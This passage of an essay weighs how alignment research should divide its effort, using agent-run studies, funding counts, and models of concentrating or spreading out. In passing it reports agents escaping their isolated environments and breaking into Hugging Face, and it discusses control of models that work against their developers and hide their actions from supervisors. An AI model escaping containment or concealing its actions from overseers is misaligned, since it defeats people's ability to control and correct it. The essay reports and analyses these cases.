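Both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines, and wrote complete papers. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but they misinterpreted the results. One reviewer called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal exists.

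The agents also committed too early. The one working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tried them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them within ten hours. This is close to what Zollman's researchers do when a few unlucky results lead them to abandon the better treatment, except that here each agent did it alone. Both agents finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unspent, so they didn't drop the ideas for lack of money. AI reviewers, including a copy of the same model, criticised the drafts through about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

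The study covered only two questions, and its reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and nearly every failure reappeared. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The main difference between the two studies was probably feedback. Chen's agents got a score after each attempt, so they could abandon a bad idea without much judgement. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or only their experiment had. Much alignment research looks more like the second case. Chen and colleagues name scalable oversight as a task where success is hard to measure.

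If agents speed up only part of a field's work, the rest limits how much the whole field speeds up. If a share s of the work goes k times as fast and the rest goes at its old speed, the field as a whole goes 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k] times as fast as before.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Overall speed if that share goes 5 times faster | Overall speed if it goes 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
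| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 14.5 |

If only half the work is automated, even infinitely fast agents could at most double the field's speed. Nobody knows what share of alignment research can be automated. For now, people still have to check the agents' work, which is slow. A person who spent one hour on each of the 1,601 methods in Chen's study would need about 40 working weeks to read them all.

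### Many copies of one researcher

A company can run thousands of copies of a model, but they may not contribute as much as thousands of different people. Chen's agents mostly converged on the same methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. These were the dominant approaches in the published literature, and every agent had read the same survey of it.

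Convergence did little harm in that study. Agents switched methods on two of the failures when another method began scoring better, and teams with more varied ideas did no better than other teams. Removing the forum where the agents read each other's results lowered their score on sycophancy from about 23% to 17%, though this comes from a single run. These results roughly match the network models, in which researchers who get clear results quickly lose little by sharing everything.

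Developers can also push agents towards variety. Chen and colleagues ran extra agents whose methods another AI had to accept as novel. On a scale up to 100, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In the later multi-turn questioning, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. An AI may judge novelty poorly, but by this measure the copies' methods were no more conventional than the people's.

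*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing results containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. The field would then reach a wrong consensus and trust a system that is not aligned. This could happen even if the agents don't sabotage the research or fail to find a solution.

Extra AI reviewers don't help much if they are copies of the same model. Suppose a reviewer misses a given flaw 20% of the time. If five reviewers err independently, all of them miss it with probability 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. But suppose the model can never detect 10% of flaws, and each copy independently misses other flaws about 11% of the time. Each copy still misses about 20% of flaws overall, but five copies together miss about one flaw in ten, and a thousand copies would do no better.

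Nobody has measured how large this blind spot is for alignment research. The two models in Kirgis's study came from different companies and failed in similar ways, which suggests that mixing developers may not be enough. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts found, but listed them among so many minor complaints that the agents didn't treat them as serious. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one. A field that relies on agents therefore still needs some people to check important results by other means, without starting from the agents' own survey of the literature.

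### When the same tools speed up AI development

Tools that speed up alignment research also speed up the work that brings transformative AI closer. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Lifland and colleagues cite, privately estimates that AI makes labour in AI research about 1.7 times as productive.

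Suppose transformative AI is T years away at today's rate of development. If AI tools make development u times faster and alignment research a times faster, transformative AI arrives in T ÷ u years, and by then the field has done as much alignment research as it would in T × a ÷ u years at today's speed. In the table, T is 4.

| Development speeds up by | Alignment research speeds up by | Calendar years left | Research done, in years at today's speed |
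|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 8 |

If AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and AI development, the amount of alignment research done before transformative AI arrives stays the same. Chen and colleagues worry that development will speed up more, because feedback on capability is easier to get. The hardest alignment failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, so a single experiment may take many long runs. But development also has slow parts, such as training runs and building data centres, so it may speed up much less than coding does.

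Companies can influence this ratio by deciding how many of their agents work on alignment, but they can't do much about tests that take a fixed amount of time. If it takes six months to see whether a model stays well-behaved in real use, researchers can run eight such tests in a row in four years. If development goes three times as fast, they have only 16 months, enough for two.

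## Should alignment research concentrate on its leading approaches now?

A field with time for only a few long tests has to choose carefully which approaches to test. Some alignment researchers want nearly everybody to work on methods that companies could use next year. Others think the field is safer if its approaches rest on different assumptions, and some think no division of researchers will be enough unless AI development slows down. Most people in the field are already concentrated on a few approaches, though nobody formally decided that they should be.

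### Where the effort goes

The most detailed public count is in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which estimates how many people work full time on most of the approaches it lists. The table adds up these estimates by group.

| Group of approaches | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (training a model towards better answers) | over 500 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a finished model) | over 100 |
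| Interpretability, 14 entries | 384 to 934 |
| Control (getting useful work from a model that may be working against its developers) | 5 to 50 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain other AI, 4 entries | 20 to 80 |
| Safety by construction (systems with built-in guarantees), 3 entries | 12 to 115 |
| Theory, 8 entries | 14 to 73 |

These totals are rough. Arb spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The interpretability total probably counts some people twice, since two of its entries name the same ten researchers. The theory total leaves out agent foundations, the study of what goals and agency are, because that entry has no estimate. Arb also says it mostly captures work that is ready to be written up as papers, so it may have missed early ideas. But the errors would have to be very large to change the overall picture, since iterative alignment has about seven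 people for each one working on theory even if every theory estimate is at its upper limit.

Most people who do iterative alignment are employed by AI companies, on the teams that adjust a model after its main training. The big companies also fund most of the work on safeguards. Still, Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies it compares, and less than 1% at one of them.

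Some approaches have very few people working on them. Arb counts three people on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI. It counts one to ten each on Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a powerful system that predicts but does not act, and on the Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict rare failures.

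Money is now arriving quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. His projection covers every cause, not just AI safety. Anthropic has since gone public, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

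Some of this money may go to the less crowded approaches. In August 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution, a new organisation that combines automated alignment research with theory, had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving and had close to 30 staff. That is over four times the $36 million grant that supports Redwood Research, the best-known group working on control. Another new organisation, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), wants to define AI safety precisely and then invent mechanisms that provably deliver it, as cryptographers did for secrecy.

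The field's funding sources could also fail together. Many approaches depend on Coefficient Giving, which also paid for Arb's review, and Chen suspects that the big individual donors have much of their wealth in AI. One person he consulted thought 10% was, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that the leading AI companies will lose 80% of their value within two years. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth less in that world, but this seems wrong for slow approaches such as theoretical work. A crash would probably delay transformative AI, giving that work a better chance of finishing just as its funders ran short of money.

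### Building on methods that companies can use

The case for concentrating starts from the deadline. In his January 2025 post *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, asked what the field would do if AI could replace top AI researchers by about 2027. His two minimum goals were to keep model weights from being stolen and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not secretly working against its developers. He prioritized security, control, monitoring what models do, keeping their written reasoning legible, and testing them for deception, with interpretability and scalable oversight as a second layer.

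Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, which Arb lists as the company's public alignment agenda, has a similar emphasis. Because powerful AI might arrive soon, the company prefers methods that it can add to its existing training process at short notice. (Arb could find no public alignment agenda from OpenAI.)

The best argument for concentrating on the leading approaches now is build time. If engineers can add a method in two months instead of eighteen, the deadline for committing to it moves sixteen months later. Companies also have to adopt a method before it protects anyone, and they already know how to use the leading ones. These methods only have to keep early systems safe enough for people to use those systems on harder versions of the alignment problem.

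Critics reply that the leading methods share assumptions that may be false. Arb's list for iterative alignment includes that AI progress is smooth, that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities, and that models learn roughly human concepts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #178*, thinks there is already evidence against such methods. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had repeatedly broken out of the isolated environments meant to contain them, and had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented this mostly as a failure of security and supervision. He thinks the incidents showed severe misalignment, caused by training that rewards models for completing tasks by any means, and that better supervision will stop working once models try harder to hide what they do.

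The incident doesn't settle the matter. Developers can study and correct a failure they catch in a current model, as supporters of iterative methods expect them to. But over 500 people were already working on those methods, so it is hard to argue that the methods mainly lacked staff.

Hobbhahn's plan is also less concentrated than the field. Control can succeed where iterative alignment fails because it doesn't assume that training has worked, but Arb counts at most 50 people working on it. Someone who fully accepts Hobbhahn's plan should want to move people into control from iterative alignment, which has at least ten times as many.

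In the network models, each trial returns a payoff that everyone can see and compare. Alignment research has no such payoff, so calculations like those below can show what would have to be true for each position to be right, but not which position is right.

Suppose that today's methods carry over to much more capable systems with probability a. If they do, the field succeeds 60% of the time when everyone works on them and 58% of the time when a tenth of the people leave, because one more person on a crowded approach adds little. If they don't carry over, they fail completely. The people who leave take up an approach that doesn't need the same assumption. It has a 10% chance of working if it is ready before the deadline, and a probability d of being ready. Moving them costs 0.02a and gains 0.1d × (1 − 0.58a), so the move helps if:

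d > 0.2a ÷ (1 − 0.58a)

| Chance that today's methods carry over | Alternative must have at least this chance of being ready in time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 38% |

Even someone who is 90% confident in today's methods should move a tenth of the researchers to an alternative if it has a good chance of being ready in time. A six-year project, which has a 37% chance of finishing in time on Kokotajlo's forecast, would be marginally worthwhile.

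The result depends heavily on how crowded the leading approaches are. If losing a tenth of their staff cut the leading approaches' success rate from 60% to 50%, someone who gives today's methods an even chance would need a 67% probability that the alternative will be ready, rather than 14%. Concentrating is therefore the right policy if the leading approaches are still short of people, or if no alternative could be built in time.

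### Approaches that fail for different reasons

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that teams should work under different assumptions because nobody knows what future AI will look like, and variety makes it more likely that some of them are right. The most important assumption on her list is how closely future systems will resemble present ones. People who expect a close resemblance run experiments on current models, while those who don't are more likely to derive safety properties from first principles. Krakovna considers a line of research worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that nobody else is covering, and she valued MIRI's controversial theoretical work because no other group shared its combination of assumptions.

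By this standard, the field is less varied than its long list of approaches suggests. Five companies that each run their own version of iterative alignment add competition but rely on roughly the same assumptions. A small team developing a method that would still work if models turned out to deceive their trainers adds more variety.

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the research training programme MATS, also argued from short timelines. He wrote that the existing teams might not have enough serial time, so the field should pursue several approaches at once and choose ones that fail for different reasons. He also thought that organisations should stay small, because they lose focus when they outgrow their managers. Hobbhahn and Kidd both assume a close deadline but disagree about whether any single set of methods is likely enough to work.

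Kidd saw a shortage of research leads as a practical obstacle. Alignment research gives little feedback about what is true, so each project needs someone who understands which danger it addresses and can change direction when AI changes. Engineers and assistants are much easier to train. He reported that Redwood had shrunk partly because it couldn't find or train enough research managers, while MIRI, after a long hiring freeze, took on five people as soon as one suitable lead joined.

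This limits what moving people can achieve. Moving a tenth of the iterative alignment staff, about 50 people, would multiply the theory staff by between 1.7 and 4.6. If each lead can direct five people, as at MIRI, the field would need ten new leads who each believed in a different approach. Without those leads, the 50 engineers would probably end up working on versions of what they were doing before.

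Automated research makes research leads scarcer relative to other research labor. The agents in Kirgis's study did all the engineering but misinterpreted their results, and Kidd thought interpretation was the hardest part of the job to staff. If this pattern holds, one good lead with a few dozen agents can now pursue an approach that used to need a team, so a small group is less likely to be too small to do useful work. The field could then support more approaches than in 2023, provided it has enough people with distinct ideas.

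The software company AE Studio funds its own "neglected approaches" team, which Arb puts at 15 people, to pursue ideas that others have passed over. The team builds prototypes and lends engineers to theorists. One of its ideas is to train a model to represent itself and other people in similar ways internally, in the hope that it will then deceive them less. The team particularly wants methods that make a model both safer and more capable, because companies would adopt those without persuasion. This answers the objection that unusual approaches take too long to reach real systems, but a method that improves capability may also bring the deadline closer.

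Funders can also cause the field to overlook approaches, because reviewers favour proposals with clear plans and predictable results. A funder's main worry when money is scarce is wasting it on a bad project, but once money is plentiful, rejecting good projects that look odd on an application form becomes the bigger loss. A funder can correct for this by giving small budgets to several grantmakers with different backgrounds, then judging the projects after six or twelve months on what they have found. This works only with good tests, because trying more approaches also makes a field more likely to adopt one that doesn't work if its tests are poor.

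### Working for a later deadline

A researcher might think that transformative AI is probably close and that nothing available soon will make it safe. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a short forum post, argues that such a person should work on projects that need many years, even if they will probably never finish. This person expects near-term work to be useless, so even a small chance of finishing a long project is better than nothing. The same reasoning supports recruiting researchers and building institutions. The writer doesn't believe that near-term work is useless, and thinks funders should support a mixture of near-term and long-term work.

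The logic is sound, but the conclusion weakens if near-term work has some value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a ten-year project that begins in January 2027 has a 24% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If finishing it would add 10 percentage points to the chance of success, its expected gain is 2.4 points, and a near-term project with a larger expected gain is better. If finishing it would add only 2 points, its expected gain falls to 0.48 points, and a near-term project expected to add half a point would be better.

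One commenter on the post disputes its premise, arguing that nobody can be confident that all near-term approaches will fail because the field has hardly tried any of them. This is less true now that over 500 people work on iterative alignment, but it still applies to control and other methods with few researchers. Someone pessimistic about the leading approaches has at least two alternatives, a long-term project or a neglected near-term one.

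The case for long projects is stronger for people who can't contribute much to short ones. A mathematician who would need two years to become useful on an AI company's training team gives up little by working on theory. Her work would also help the field if advanced AI arrives later than expected, because a field with only short-term projects would then have to start its deeper research from nothing.

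### When researchers agree independently

Variety has little value if it comes from people working on ideas they think are bad. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said that people who stay in the field longer tend to converge. He said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had started from very different directions but were all working on basically the same problem, which is how minds form abstractions and where human concepts come from. He compared research to a game in which the main obstacles become visible only after several moves. If he is right, funders who pay researchers to spread out may be steering them away from the central problem.

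Agreement of this kind can be strong evidence. Suppose ten problems might be the central one, and three researchers each independently have a 30% chance of choosing the right one, with the remaining 70% split evenly among the other nine. All three choose the right problem 2.7% of the time (0.3³) and the same wrong problem about 0.4% of the time. So when all three agree, they are right about 86% of the time, though each alone is usually wrong.

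This calculation is valid only if the three reached their views independently. Suppose there is some chance that all of them adopted the view of one influential person, who also has a 30% chance of being right.

| Chance that all three followed one person | Chance that they are right, given that they agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 32% |

Even a small chance that three people share a common source removes most of the evidence their agreement provides, because three people who follow one person always agree, while three independent people rarely do. Wentworth, Garrabrant and Christiano all belonged to a small community that discussed the same ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be. It is still some evidence, since they began with different methods.

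Wentworth's argument doesn't support today's concentration, though. Arb estimates that only one to ten people work on natural abstractions, the category that includes Wentworth's work and some of Garrabrant's, and another one to ten on the kind of theory Christiano's group does. Those who accept the argument should want more people there. The 500 or so people doing iterative alignment agree on it mostly because companies hired them to improve products, so their agreement would look much the same whether or not the approach would work on more capable systems.

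The argument does give good advice to individuals. Researchers who think an approach is hopeless will probably do poor work on it, so a field that wants variety should find and fund people who already hold unusual views instead of assigning sceptics to neglected approaches.

### Serial time and slowing down

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubts that any division of the present field would be enough. In a 2022 post on technological development, he argued that alignment research needs serial time, and that work that brings advanced AI closer uses it up. He therefore rejects the common defence that research is good on balance if it helps alignment more than capabilities. Such research may add a lot of parallel work, which the field could have got by hiring, but use up months of serial time that nobody can replace. This counts against AE Studio's preference for methods that improve both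 alignment and capabilities.

Soares added in *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023) that talented researchers tend to have their own vision of how to solve the problem, and that one person's work rarely speeds up another's. In what he called a "crappy toy model", every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. A hundred researchers would then all solve the problem in year 30, and none would solve it sooner. If the deadline were ten years away, neither concentrating nor spreading out would make any difference.

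People who favour variety object that some visions will take much less than 30 years. The table assumes, like Soares, that every vision would eventually succeed, after 30 years on average. In the first two columns, a vision has the same chance of succeeding each year. In the last column, it cannot succeed in the first ten years.

| Number of separate visions | Success within 5 years | Success within 12 years | Success within 12 years if each needs at least 10 |
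|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 57% | 86% | 39% |
| 20 | 96% | over 99% | 86% |

If times vary this much and have no minimum, twenty separate visions are almost enough to meet a five-year deadline, and slowing down adds little. With a ten-year minimum, every vision misses a five-year deadline. Moving the deadline to year 12 then raises the chance of success from zero to 86% with twenty visions, but only to 10% with one. In that case, neither slowing down nor spreading out achieves much without the other.

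These percentages are far too high for real alignment research, where most visions would probably never succeed, so the comparison between columns matters more. Soares and his critics disagree mainly about the shortest time in which any approach could work, and so far nobody has good evidence about that.

A slowdown also has to be possible. Soares has been trying to persuade politicians, and reports that a Washington meeting planned for one representative drew at least six, some of whom asked how much time was left (Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). The same post cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, though another pollster found AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. Politicians often do little about issues that voters have opinions on but don't vote on.

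Some popular measures would give alignment researchers little extra time. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that voters backed restrictions on data centres, or rejected new centres, in 44 of the 45 local and state ballots with complete counts in November 2026. It notes that companies can build elsewhere and that engineers can improve AI through better algorithms without new computers. It also describes a dispute among people worried about AI risk over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. A developer that stops alone gives up its lead and may barely delay advanced AI.

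Some people at AI companies may be able to slow things down or make better use of the time. In October 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a piece by Rob Wiblin urging AI company staff to check whether their current project was their best chance to delay self-improving AI or keep it from going badly, and to move immediately if it wasn't (80,000 Hours, 2026). Moving that fast suits engineers with general skills better than a theorist halfway through a ten-year project, who would lose most of her work.

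### What has to be true

Each position depends on a different mix of facts about the problem. The table sets out what would make each one the best policy.

| Position | How hard the problem is | Shared assumptions | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on leading methods | Today's methods are nearly good enough | The assumptions behind them are probably true | Nothing else could be ready by the deadline |
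| Spread out | No approach is likely to work, but several might | Leading methods may all fail for one reason | Some alternatives can be ready in time |
| Work on long projects | Nothing available soon will work | All near-term methods rest on something false | Long, but a late deadline is still possible |
| Let researchers converge | One central obstacle blocks most routes | Researchers reached the same view separately | Long enough for deep work on one problem |
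| Slow AI down | Every approach needs many years in sequence | Matters less, since even sound approaches would be late | Longer than any likely deadline |

Full concentration is the hardest option to justify in one respect, because all of its conditions have to hold at once. If the leading methods are nearly good enough but an alternative could also be ready in time, almost nothing is lost by moving a few people to it. Working only on long projects is also hard to justify, since a single promising near-term method removes the reason for ignoring near-term work. Spreading out needs only moderate doubt about the leading methods and a few alternatives that can be built quickly. Both seem likely, but finding people to lead the alternatives is an obstacle.

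This favours moving some researchers rather than splitting the field evenly. A field with over 500 people on one group of methods and perhaps 50 on theory could move 50 more into control, theory and other areas with few researchers while leaving the leading approaches nearly as strong. Slowing AI down competes with this less than it seems to, because politicians, company executives and campaigners would do most of that work.

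### One international project or several

Several people have proposed that governments merge the leading AI efforts into one international project. The strictest version, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, is a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced systems. A joint project might delay the deadline by removing the pressure to race, and it might also make alignment researchers think more alike.

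The main argument for merging the companies into one project is that they wouldn't have to worry about overtaking each other, so the project could stop for a year if its tests went badly. It could also protect one set of weights instead of five and bring the field's few good research leads together. But competitors outside the project would still limit how long it could pause if they were close behind. The project would also have more chips than any one company had, so without an agreement on pace it might reach transformative AI sooner than the separate companies would have.

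Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought considered a narrower proposal in their 2024 essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* They thought its effect on racing was unclear, since a single Western project might alarm China and intensify the race with it. They worried most about concentrated power, because the people who controlled the only advanced AI would face few checks, whereas several projects can limit one another. An international project would threaten its member countries less, but somebody would still have to control it.

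Several projects can also check one another's research, since a rival has a strong motive to find the flaw in a method that its competitor calls safe. A single project may develop one way of working, with one director, one set of preferred tests, and promotions for people who support the chosen approach. Its staff could then reach a wrong consensus because nobody with resources disagreed, even if no experiment happened to mislead them.

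Variety among projects helps only until they release their systems. Suppose three projects each choose their own alignment method, each method independently has a 70% chance of working, and one misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster. The chance that all three systems are safe is 0.7³, or about 34%. A single project using one method has a 70% chance of a safe system. If that project instead has three teams develop different methods, and it can tell which of them work, the chance rises to about 97%, because only one method has to work. If all three methods depend on an assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, and they work whenever it is true, the chance falls back to 70%.

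The last case suggests what a merger has to preserve. Suppose separate projects pursue the five independent approaches from the earlier example, share their discoveries, and can recognise a success. The chance that at least one approach works is 41%. Now suppose merging the projects gains enough time to raise each approach's chance from 10% to 16%.

| Approaches the merged project keeps | Chance that at least one works |
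|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 58% |

The merged project has to keep at least three of the five approaches going to match the separate projects. If its director used the merger to cut duplication and pursue only the best two, the loss of variety would outweigh the benefit of the extra time. The merger could still be worthwhile, because the separate projects would do worse than 41% if they kept their results secret or released unsafe systems.

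The usual remedy is to have independent teams inside one project. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, the ATLAS and CMS teams use the same accelerator but built different detectors and analyse their own data. When both reported a new particle in July 2012, each result was a check on the other, and physicists soon accepted that they had found a Higgs boson. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1952, when it opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor.

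An alignment project could give each team its own lead, its own starting assumptions and its own budget until a fixed date. The teams could keep interim results to themselves for a few months, as the Event Horizon Telescope's imaging teams did, and then test one another's methods. They would have to share urgent safety discoveries right away, and the project would need a rule for choosing one method before release. Funders can try the same thing on a small scale. Resolution, which has merged with Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside models during training, intends to divide its money among several research bets.

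Separate teams are still vulnerable to failures in whatever they share. In September 2008 a faulty electrical connection in CERN's accelerator stopped both detector teams' work for more than a year. Teams in an alignment project would probably share computers, a security system and a director who could close any team. If they also relied on copies of the same AI model, three teams with different leads and theories could still miss the same flaw.
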